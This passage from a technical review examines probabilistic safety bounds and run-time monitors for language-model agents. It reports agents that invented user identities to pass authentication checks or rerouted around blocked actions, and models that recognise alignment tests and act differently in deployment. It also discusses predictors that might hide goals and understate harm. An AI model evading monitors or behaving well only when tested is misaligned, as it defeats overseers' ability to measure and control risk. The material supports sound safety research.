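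TempestPy applies its threshold to each action separately, so a threshold of 0.05 does not limit the risk of a whole run to 0.05. The library also has to list every state of the model, which restricts it to small models. A companion library, MiniGridSafe, writes the PRISM model automatically for grid worlds, but for other environments the engineer usually has to build the model.

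## Language models and the agents built on them

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Text generation is therefore a Markov chain in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the model supplies the transition probabilities.

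This chain is far too large to build. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token continuations. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as a browser or a command line, is even harder to model. Its state includes its notes, its files and whatever the tools return, and nobody knows the probability that a website will show a certain page or that a colleague will send a certain reply.

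Harm is also harder to label. An engineer can mark a crash as a bad state in one line of PRISM, but whether a text is harmful depends on its meaning, so a person or a classifier has to judge it. When harm is rare, even small classifier errors can greatly distort its measured rate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless responses. It will flag about 1.1% of all responses, about eleven times the true rate of harm.

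### Bounds on the harm in one response

For a fixed prompt, an engineer can sample responses, count the harmful ones and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of harm. The interval gives a useful upper bound but a poor lower one. If the probability of harm is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no harmful response, which makes the lower end of the interval zero. Even if the sample contains one harmful response, the lower end of a 95% interval is only 2.5 in a million.

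*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a lower bound from the token probabilities instead. The possible responses form a tree, and the probability of following a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. The method assumes that once the beginning of a response is harmful, every continuation is harmful too. It can therefore count the full probability of a harmful beginning toward the bound without examining the continuations.

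Suppose someone has found two harmful beginnings of responses. One has four tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.001. The other has three, with probabilities 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.0006. If neither is a continuation of the other, the probability of a harmful response is at least 0.001 + 0.0006 = 0.0016.

This bound is computed from the model's own probabilities rather than estimated from a sample, so it has no confidence error. It depends on the harm classifier, but a person can read the few branches that make up the total and remove any false alarms.

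A lower bound of 0.0016 refutes the claim that the probability of harm is at most 0.001, but no lower bound can prove such a claim. If the search finds nothing harmful, the lower bound is zero, and a lower bound of zero holds for every model.

Establishing the limit from the tree would require finding harmless responses with a total probability of at least 0.999. For responses of 200 tokens, leaving out the least likely tokens that make up 1% of the probability at each step would leave only 0.99²⁰⁰ = 13% of the total probability. Sampling takes much less computation, since the zero-failure rule requires only 2,995 harmless responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, but an estimate may be above or below the true value.

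All these figures apply to one prompt and one way of choosing tokens. If the software always picks the most likely token, the response to a given prompt is always the same, so its probability of harm is either 0 or 1.

### Checking a pruned tree

A model checker can handle the tree if someone cuts it down first. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, present LLMChecker, which does this as follows:

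1. It asks the language model for the probabilities of the next token.
2. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.8, or until it has a maximum number of them, such as 15.
3. It sends the remaining probability to a separate end state.
4. It repeats this for each text it has kept, up to a chosen length.
5. It labels the texts with a scoring program and passes the chain to Storm.

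In one test, the language model Mistral-7B continued the words "The player won because" for five tokens. LLMChecker calculated a probability of 0.0365 that the text would lean towards male terms and 0.003 that it would lean towards female ones. The chain for the first query had 255,085 states and took about 13 hours to build and check.

These probabilities are exact for the pruned tree, but not for the language model. The model's true probability lies between the pruned tree's figure and that figure plus all the probability in the separate end states. With a share of 0.8 kept at each step, those states can hold up to 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the total after five tokens, and more where the maximum of 15 tokens applies. The true probability of a male-leaning text could therefore be anywhere from 0.0365 to 0.71 or higher.

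Pruning may lose much less than this in practice. In a two-token test with a smaller model, reducing the maximum from 32,000 tokens to nine cut the number of states from 9,637 to 499 and lowered the result only from 0.005 to 0.004. But that is still a fifth of the measured probability, and rare harms are the most likely to be pruned.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of pruning to 100 harmful requests. They kept at most two tokens at each of eight steps, giving at most 256 endings per request, and had another language model judge whether each ending was harmful. When the software always picked the most likely token, none of the four models gave a harmful response. But the average probability of a harmful ending in the pruned trees was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

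The hundredfold difference is informative because a test with one response per request would have rated all four models equally safe. The individual figures are less reliable. They cover only the first eight tokens of an answer, and a model that begins to comply may still refuse a sentence later, so the totals are not strict lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. Kapoor and colleagues also note that the figures depend on which model acts as judge. The four models are small and old by current standards, and the method needs token probabilities, which companies often do not release for their strongest models.

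Checking is easier when a sequence model has a narrow task and the requirements are precise. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, studied a GPT-2 model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part and was 100% accurate on its test set. For each input, their method extracts a Markov chain from the model's token probabilities and uses PRISM to check requirements such as the order of the steps.

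This showed how much probability the model gave to plans that break a constraint. Such plans never appear when the software always picks the most likely token, but they can appear when it samples. Spieker and colleagues also combined the results for individual inputs to find the share that meet a requirement, and used this to find the smallest fraction of the training data needed for an ordering requirement to hold across the inputs. Test accuracy could not have provided either result.

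### Language models as policies

A language model can also choose the actions in an MDP that an engineer has already defined. Its text then matters only because it determines the action, so the resulting Markov chain can be small. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this chain state by state, as COOL-MC does for a trained network. For each state, the tool sends the language model a text description and reads an action from the reply.

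For the ten deliveries, the tool would need only ten prompts, such as "You have completed three of ten deliveries. Do you take the fast route or the slow route?" If the language model chose the slow route for the first eight deliveries and the fast route for the last two, Storm would calculate a crash probability of 0.047, and the policy would meet the limit of 0.05.

The result holds only for the prompts and answers used in the check. A language model that samples its replies might choose the slow route when the tool queries it and the fast route in use. The engineer can prevent this by making the replies repeatable, or can estimate the probability of each action and average over the actions, as for a network that randomises. Changing the wording of a prompt, such as from "three of ten" to "3 of 10", could also change an answer, and the engineer would then have to check the policy again.

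"Memoryless" in the title means that each prompt describes only the current state. Most agents in use also see their earlier actions and the results. If the delivery agent's prompt listed the route it had taken on every previous delivery, the agent could face up to 1,023 different prompts instead of ten. For an agent that reads web pages and emails, no such list of prompts exists.

### ProbGuard: predicting harm from past runs

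For agents that use tools, researchers have therefore tried to learn a small Markov chain from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind, which its developers tested on simulated household robots and self-driving cars. It works in five steps:

1. The engineer chooses predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "the stove is on". Each combination of answers is one symbolic state, so ten predicates give up to 1,024 states.
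2. The program converts recorded runs into sequences of symbolic states. It estimates each transition probability from how often one state followed another.
3. PRISM calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each state in the chain.
4. While the agent works, the monitor determines the current symbolic state and looks up that probability.
5. If the probability is above a threshold, the monitor intervenes. It can halt the agent or send it a new prompt asking it to reconsider.

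Take a household agent that must not leave the kitchen while the stove is on. In the recorded runs, suppose the agent turned the stove on half the time and otherwise finished its task. Once the stove was on, the agent turned it off again in 90% of cases and walked out in the other 10%. If *x* is the probability of eventually walking out with the stove on, starting with the stove off, then

*x* = 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9*x*), so *x* = 0.091.

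With the stove on, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.091 = 0.182. A monitor with a threshold of 0.15 would let the agent start work but would intervene as soon as the agent turned the stove on. It would act before anything had gone wrong, but it would also interrupt every task that involves cooking, even though 82% of those runs would have ended safely.

The household experiments show the same problem. With the monitor at its strictest settings and halting enabled, unsafe outcomes fell from 40.63% to 2.60% of runs, but completed tasks fell from 59.38% to 10.42%. Without the monitor, the two figures add up to 100%, which suggests that every run ended in either a completed task or an unsafe outcome. With the monitor, they add up to 13%, so it apparently halted about 87% of runs.

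A monitor that halted runs at random would have to halt 93.6% of them to bring unsafe outcomes down to 2.60%, and only 3.8% of runs would then complete their tasks. With ProbGuard, 10.42% of runs completed their tasks, nearly three times as many, so its predictions are informative. They are still far from precise, because the monitor prevented about 1.3 task completions for every unsafe outcome it prevented. A higher threshold halts fewer runs and lets more harm through. Sending a new prompt instead of halting allows the agent to finish its task, but safety then depends on how the agent responds.

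The agent in these experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Its transition probabilities are weak evidence of how an agent built on a current model would behave. Switching to a current model, or substantially changing the prompt or tools, would require new recordings and a new chain.

Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs, but the paper's formula for certifying a chain requires between hundreds and about 100,000 samples. If 30 visits to a state include no unsafe transition, the zero-failure rule supports an upper limit no lower than 0.095 on the probability of one. The experiments therefore support ProbGuard as a useful warning system but do not establish a limit on the probability of harm.

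### Where the states come from

ProbGuard's predictions also depend on the predicates. If no predicate records whether a pan is on the stove, the chain treats an empty stove and a stove with a pan of hot oil on it as the same state and gives both the same average risk.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a similar monitor that learns while the agent is running. It converts the agent's inputs and outputs into events and uses them to update an MDP, which a model checker then analyses. A developer had to write the conversion rules by hand and revise them whenever the agent changed.

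*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces these rules with a decision tree learned from recorded runs. The tree consists of questions such as "Has the agent written any files?", chosen to best predict which tool the agent will use next. Each leaf becomes a state, and each kind of tool becomes an action. Storm then calculates the highest possible probability of success and the lowest probability of failure.

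Both values are best cases because they assume the most favourable choice of tools. A warning based on the lowest probability of failure appears only when even the best choices would leave a high risk, so the agent's actual choices could still be risky when there is no warning. A limit on harm must be based on the highest probability of failure, or on the probability for the agent's own pattern of tool use.

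TriCEGAR also assigns zero probability to any transition that never occurred in the recorded runs. This is reasonable for detecting unusual behaviour, because anything new stands out, but dangerous for estimating risk, because a failure missing from those runs counts as impossible. In a small test on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal runs of a file-handling agent, the program detected unusually long or short runs and unusual mixtures of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms for the mixtures. Koohestani and colleagues attribute these false alarms to states that cover too many different situations, and the step that would split such states is still unfinished.

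A learned chain also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Suppose an agent usually retries a command after one failure, but after three failures starts deleting files to make the command work. A chain with a single "retry" state averages over these cases, so it overstates the danger after the first failure and understates it after the third.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a program that tests this assumption. The program groups the recorded steps into states, fits a chain, and checks whether the chain predicts how long successful runs take. It also checks whether a model that uses the previous state as well as the current one fits the data better by enough to justify its extra parameters. This second check is essential because, on 15 sets of simulated runs in which the previous state did matter, the run-length check rejected none of the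 chains and the second check rejected all of them.

This program adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition, so none has a probability of zero. With six states, two possible endings and 30 visits to a state, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/38 = 0.026. This estimate is safer than zero, but it reflects the correction rather than the agent's behavior. Neither zero nor 0.026 is useful for checking a limit of 0.001.

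On seven sets of simulated runs, the fitted chains predicted the probability of success within any given number of steps with an error of at most about 0.053. That is accurate enough for deciding how many steps to allow an agent, but not for checking a strict risk limit. The method has not yet been tested on recordings of real agents. *ATLAS* (2026) also learns Markov chains from agents' recorded runs, using a language model to help group the steps. It aims to discover the agents' strategies.

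### Forecasts from a language model

A monitor can also use a language model, rather than a learned chain, to predict what is likely to happen next. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. In the strictest version, a language model forecast the consequences of each proposed action, and the monitor sent risky actions back for revision. The table compares results from this version with results without forecasts. The score for digital tasks measures how well the agent kept to the safety rules, and the figure for household tasks is the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful.

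| Agent's model | Safety score, digital tasks (out of 100) | Safe successes, household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

All four agents followed the rules better in digital tasks, but only one had more safe successes in household tasks. The monitor used 6.31 times as many tokens per digital task. When the agent could decide whether to ask for a forecast and how to use it, the safety score on digital tasks fell for two of the four models.

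The forecasts missed many risky cases even when their overall accuracy was high, because most actions are harmless and a forecaster that rarely predicts harm is usually right. They also became much less reliable further ahead, where prediction would be most useful.

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the forecasts, and some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent stop and reconsider, regardless of the warning's content. The same could be true when ProbGuard sends a new prompt. An experiment could test this by sending the same number of prompts at random moments.

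### Bounds on single tool calls

A monitor that checks only whether the next tool call breaks a rule does not have to forecast the agent's behaviour. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule against sending confidential information to an outside service. In its example, the agent's next tool call would send a text based on two earlier messages. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and the second 0.25.

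A monitor that applied a threshold of 0.5 to each message would allow the call. But the chance that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.59 if the two are independent, and 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 if they are never both confidential. Nobody knows how the classifier's errors are related, so a safe monitor has to use 0.70.

Assuming that failures are independent can be far more misleading when a leak requires several failures at once. If a detector and a redaction tool each miss 1% of names, 0.01% of names get past both if their failures are independent, but 1% do if both miss the same unusual names.

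The exact worst case is the solution of a linear program with one variable for every combination of facts, or about a million variables for 20 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a much smaller problem that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the smaller problem's answer is never below the true worst case, so the monitor may block too much but cannot underestimate the risk if its inputs are correct. To get those inputs, they test each tool on examples with known answers and take a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate.

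Unlike ProbGuard's prediction, this is an upper bound, but it depends on the strong assumption that an attacker cannot make the tools fail more often than they did in testing. An attacker who can plant a message for the agent to read may also be able to word it so that the classifier misses it. The assumption is more plausible if the classifier sees only text from trusted sources or is robust to changes in wording.

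The bound also covers only the agent's history and the proposed call, so the risks of permitted calls can add up over a run, as they do under a shield with a fixed threshold for each action.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that no current system reliably ensures, at scale, that a task made up of individually safe actions is safe as a whole. It rates run-time monitors, including ProbGuard, as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated improvement, but notes that their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. Model checking can handle requirements about whole runs, but realistic tasks have too many states for it.

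One reason is that agents react to being blocked. The survey describes tests in which agents invented user identities to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after a monitor had blocked the direct one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that recordings of an agent without a monitor may therefore not reveal how safe or useful it will be with one. A chain learned from unmonitored runs still applies if the monitor halts the agent, because the run ends there. If the monitor sends a new prompt instead, the agent continues under conditions the recordings never covered.

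Ray also distinguishes rules that a monitor can enforce exactly from rules that depend on a fallible judge. In one example, an assistant handles email and payments. The rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients needs a classifier to recognise personal data. Statistical calibration can limit the share of violations that the classifier misses, but only if future violations resemble those in the calibration data, and sometimes only by blocking every email. The payment software can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient exactly, by adding up the day's transfers and refusing any that would exceed the limit, whatever the language model proposes.

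## What happens when the model of the environment is wrong

Model checkers, shields and learned chains all calculate the probability of harm in a model. The probability in the real system can be very different, even when every number in the model is nearly right.

### How small errors grow

Suppose that, in the model, an agent causes harm with probability 0.00001 in each step, finishes safely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Its probability of eventually causing harm is then 0.5. If the true probability of harm per step is 0.00002, the eventual probability is 0.00002/0.00003 = 0.67. An error of 0.00001 in the per-step probability therefore changes the result by 0.17. With a deadline of 100 steps, the two results would be about 0.001 and 0.002, a difference of only 0.001 but still a factor of two.

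In 2020, researchers proved a bound on how far the answer from a learned Markov chain can be from the truth. It concerns the states from which the agent could still reach the bad state but has not yet done so. From each of these states, there is some probability that the outcome is settled within ℓ steps, either because the agent reaches the bad state or because it no longer can. The lowest of these probabilities is the conditioning of the chain, Cond. If the true and learned transition probabilities out of any state differ by at most η in total, then

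|true probability − learned probability| < ℓη / Cond.

In the example, the chance that a step settles the outcome is 0.00002, so Cond = 0.00002 for ℓ = 1. Raising the chance of harm by 0.00001 lowers the chance of continuing by the same amount, so η is also 0.00002. The bound is therefore 1, which is useless. To guarantee an error below 0.01, η must be no more than 0.0000002. The delivery agent that retries on the fast route is much less sensitive because each attempt settles the outcome with probability 0.92, so an η of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.0011.

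Learning a badly conditioned chain takes an enormous amount of data. In the example, for a precision of 0.01 and a confidence error α of 0.05, the sampling rule requires about 1.5 trillion observed steps. Counting violations takes 18,445 runs of about 50,000 steps each, or 0.9 billion steps. But the learned chain is accurate for every property in CTL, the non-probabilistic logic on which PCTL is based, including properties the engineer thinks of later. The researchers also proved that no finite sample can guarantee this accuracy for every LTL formula.

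The bound requires the true and learned chains to have the same possible transitions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) allocates part of the confidence error to wrong estimates and part to transitions missing from the data. An engineer can control the second part only by knowing a lower limit on the transition probabilities, which is also needed when sampling runs without a deadline.

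### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An engineer who does not know a transition probability exactly can give it a range. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting model as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an adversary called nature chooses the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set, which contains all the values the engineer considers possible. In an interval MDP, this set is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability.

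For example, suppose a robot has two working states, normal and faulty. From the normal state, it develops a fault with probability *p*, between 0.01 and 0.03, and otherwise finishes its task. From the faulty state, it crashes with probability *q*, between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise returns to normal. If *x* is the probability of a crash starting from normal, then

*x* = *p* · (*q* + (1 − *q*) · *x*), so *x* = *pq* / (1 − *p*(1 − *q*)).

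| | *p* | *q* | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| Middle of both ranges | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0041 |
| Worst case | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.0092 |

The robot meets a risk limit of 0.005 if the engineer uses the middle values, but not in the worst case. A larger model needs robust value iteration, which, like Lu and Yi's certificate, takes the worst case at every update. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that PRISM and Storm can both do this.

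Worst-case analysis can be too cautious when the unknown probabilities are linked. Suppose the uncertainty about the robot comes from its fault detector. A sensitive detector reports more faults, but the extra ones are minor, so *p* = 0.03 goes with *q* = 0.1, and *p* = 0.01 goes with *q* = 0.3. If *pq* is always 0.003, the probability of a crash is at most 0.0031, and the robot meets the limit after all. The interval model gives 0.0092 because it allows the highest *p* to occur with the highest *q*.

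Researchers call an uncertainty set rectangular if the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. Robust value iteration relies on this independence. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that rectangular sets let the software find the worst case separately for each state and action, whereas problems in which the probabilities are linked can be much harder to solve.

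The worst-case risk can also depend on whether the unknown probabilities are set before or after the agent acts. Suppose one of two bridges has a crash probability of 0.02 and the other 0.001, but the agent does not know which is which. If the weaker bridge is set after the agent picks one, the worst-case risk is always 0.02. If it is set beforehand, the agent can lower its worst-case risk to 0.0105 by tossing a coin to choose a bridge. Suilen and colleagues point out that this difference affects both the best policy and its value, although papers often don't state which order they assume.

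Ranges are least useful when they are wide compared with the probabilities. Suppose 100,000 recorded steps of the agent in the first example contain neither harm nor a safe finish. The zero-failure rule then supports an upper limit of 0.00003 on the probability of each per step. Harm is eventually certain if its probability is 0.00003 and that of a safe finish is zero, and impossible if the values are reversed, so the probability of eventual harm could be anything from 0 to 1. An interval MDP allows the worst value at every step, whereas CVaR's adversary has a limited budget for the whole run.

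### Errors that more data cannot fix

Ranges calculated from data account for having too few samples, but not for most other ways a model can be wrong. The table gives examples for the delivery agent.

| Error | Example | What more of the same data would do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | 1,000 slow trips without a crash | Narrow the range |
| Missing state | The model has no state for a flooded road | Nothing, if the records do not mention flooding |
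| Forgotten history | The model ignores how hot the brakes are | Give a precise average over hot and cold brakes |
| Changed conditions | All the data come from summer, and the agent also works in winter | Give a precise estimate for summer |
| Adversary | Someone learns the agent's route and blocks it | Describe trips before the attack |
| Incomplete label | Only crashes count as bad, but the agent also forces cyclists off the road | Give a precise probability for the wrong event |

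A planner can misjudge risk, even with unlimited data, if its model leaves out relevant history. Suppose a fast trip has a crash probability of 0.01 after a slow trip, when the brakes are cool, and 0.05 after another fast trip. In all the recorded runs, the agent alternated between slow and fast trips. A model that ignores the brakes would estimate the crash probability of ten fast trips in a row, starting with cool brakes, at 0.096, but the true probability is 0.376. A planner rewarded for fast trips is likely to choose this pattern because the model understates its risk.

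Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe to use for decisions. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, the evaluation of outcomes, the execution of actions, and later updates. In the brake example, the model predicts the recorded runs well.

An engineer can widen a range by hand to allow for winter, or add an attacker's options to the model as actions. Both steps help only against problems the engineer has thought of. The confidence error α also no longer applies to the result, because the widened range comes from judgement instead of samples.

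### Tests that the agent recognises

For language models, an important change in conditions is the move from testing to use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that safety tests usually assume that a language model follows the same policy in both. A language model that can recognise a test may follow a different policy in each. Its belief about whether it is being tested is then part of the state, and a model of the environment that omits this belief is wrong.

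The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found evidence of this problem in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack parties outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked most often. It mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models attacked rarely or never but suspected an alignment test much more often, so the researchers could not tell whether they were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

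A test can also overstate how dangerous a model is if the model attacks only because it treats the victims as fictional. In 89% of runs, the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its test results hard to interpret.

An earlier report, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), suggests that models recognize tests more from unusual scenarios than from the testing software. Models did little better than chance at distinguishing records of real coding work from ordinary coding tasks run in the institute's software. But when asked, two Anthropic models could distinguish real work from tests of whether they would sabotage safety research.

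Discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested would not solve the problem. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

Suppose an agent recognises 98% of tests and behaves safely in those, but causes harm in 2% of all other runs. Its probability of harm is 0.0004 in testing and 0.02 in use. It has a 30% chance of completing 2,995 test runs without harm, and under the zero-failure rule that result would count as evidence that the probability of harm is at most 0.001. That limit is correct for the tests, but the probability of harm in use is 20 times higher than the limit.

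### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees from small models to powerful AI systems acting in the real world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its environment;
- a safety specification, which states what the system must or must not bring about;
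- a verifier, which provides the assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The delivery example has all three on a small scale: a PRISM model, a PCTL formula and Storm. The programme is much more ambitious because its world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, the model should over-approximate the world, allowing everything that could really happen and perhaps more. Its errors would then only make a system look more dangerous than it is, as with MOSAIC's boxes. The world model can also be a set of models, such as an interval MDP, or a probability distribution over models.

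*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the programme among its research directions but notes that such world models are still hard to build. Critics doubt that anyone can build a useful one for an open environment. A supporter's post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, considers two critiques the most substantive: *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson.

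It is hard to make a model of the physical world both sound and informative. A driving model that lets pedestrians do anything physically possible is sound, but under it almost no car could safely move. Ruling out unlikely behaviour makes the model useful, but then the guarantee depends on how unlikely that behaviour really is. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. The critic adds that the programme's plans for run-time monitoring would be pointless if it really had a guarantee. This argument is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is correct, and a monitor can check for signs that the model is wrong.

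People are even harder to model. Another critic in the same discussion asks how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. *AI and World Models* (2026), which supports the use of world models, agrees that they must include the human social world, because AI actions can have unforeseen consequences there too. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that properties that depend on meaning usually have no mathematical form, so formal verification often cannot handle them.

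Martinez Suñe, a supporter of the programme, replies that it does not promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can itself set a limit on the probability of harm. This corrects a misunderstanding, but the probability still has to come from a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also says that the world model need not be complete, and that how detailed it must be depends on the specification and how people will use the system. A controller for a chemical plant, for example, may need no model of psychology if it never communicates with anyone. The critic who asked about psychology wants to know what share of economically valuable work such restricted systems could do, which is probably the most important question for the programme.

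Some supporters also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a formal proof only for statements that follow from given axioms. They take it to mean that every true safety property has a formal proof. But the axioms here include the world model, and critics dispute whether that model describes the world correctly.

The case for guarantees is strongest in computer security, where people designed the environment and its rules are mostly explicit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems, or that a process can read and write only the files it is allowed to. Such proofs used to take a lot of expert work, but AI coding agents could greatly reduce it. That would make verification much better, but it would not establish how people or the physical world behave.

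Another approach is to learn the world model and check it at the same time. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic abstraction as they learn, and cites work in which researchers could measure the abstraction's error. A measured error is much more useful than an unknown one, but the error may be different in conditions the researchers didn't test.

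### Bounding harm across many theories

A designer can consider many world models at once instead of trusting one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and others, starts with a set of theories about the world, each with a prior probability. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule makes the theories that predicted them well more probable and the others less probable. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

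The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below α times its prior, however long the observations continue. The reason is the same as for certificate functions. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability never rises on average, so the chance that the reciprocal ever reaches 1/α times its starting value is at most α.

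This leads to a cautious rule for blocking actions. The designer picks a cutoff θ smaller than α times the prior of the true theory and keeps every theory whose posterior is at least θ. With probability at least 1 − α, the true theory is always among those kept, so the highest probability of harm under any of them is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and α is 0.05, so that θ must be below 0.0005. The designer chooses 0.0004. After some observations, three theories remain:

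| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the proposed action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.980 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.9 |

Averaging over the posterior gives a probability of harm of 0.0012, but the cautious bound is 0.9 because theory C's posterior is still above the cutoff. A single harmless trial of the action would cut C's posterior to about 0.0001 and lower the bound to 0.01. But the rule forbids that trial for any risk limit below 0.9, so the evidence against C has to come from something other than trying the action.

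The theorem assumes that the true theory is in the collection and has a prior above zero, so it does not help with a hazard missing from every theory. The designer has to choose θ without knowing which theory is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which develops the approach further, favours theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. If a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, θ has to be below 4 × 10⁻³². With θ that low, a great many far-fetched theories could block an action. Like a shield's fixed threshold, the bound applies to each action separately, not to the whole run.

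Nobody can calculate an exact posterior over all plausible theories of the world, so the 2025 proposal, called Scientist AI, would train a neural network to approximate it. This creates a new risk, because the network might learn to pursue a goal of its own and understate the harm of actions that serve it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to bound that risk. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with a guardrail that withholds predictions it judges harmful, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. They group possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far each is from the posterior, and prove that

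P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *K* · *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and *K* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one in a million predictors is dangerous at each level of loss and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the bound is 0.001.

The proof takes only a few lines once *K* exists, so the argument depends on whether *K* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They expect *K* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions. They call such training consequence-invariant, meaning that swapping futures the prior treats as equivalent does not change it.

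They illustrate this symmetry with a point that moves left or right along a line, where forecasting a move to the right makes that move more likely. A predictor could steer the point to position 5 by forecasting "right" whenever the point is below 5 and "left" whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because if it pushes the point right at one position, it must push it left equally hard at the mirror-image position on the other side of zero. It could still steer the point to zero, which is its own mirror image. The safety argument requires this symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly not have it.

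One objection is that a network may encode information that its answers do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the network must express its reasoning in statements whose probabilities it also estimates, and that training penalises inconsistencies between them. They accept that this does not fully solve the problem, since some of that information may never appear in words, but argue that a network with a hidden dangerous goal would still need the coordinated errors that the theorem treats as rare.

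The theorem measures harm according to the posterior, so it does not cover hazards that the data fail to reveal. It also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors. Even with a perfect predictor, safety depends on the further assumption that many individually acceptable predictions do not add up to an unacceptable risk. Nobody can calculate *K* or *R* in practice. Researchers could show that *R* is not small by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but failing to find any would not show that *R* is small.
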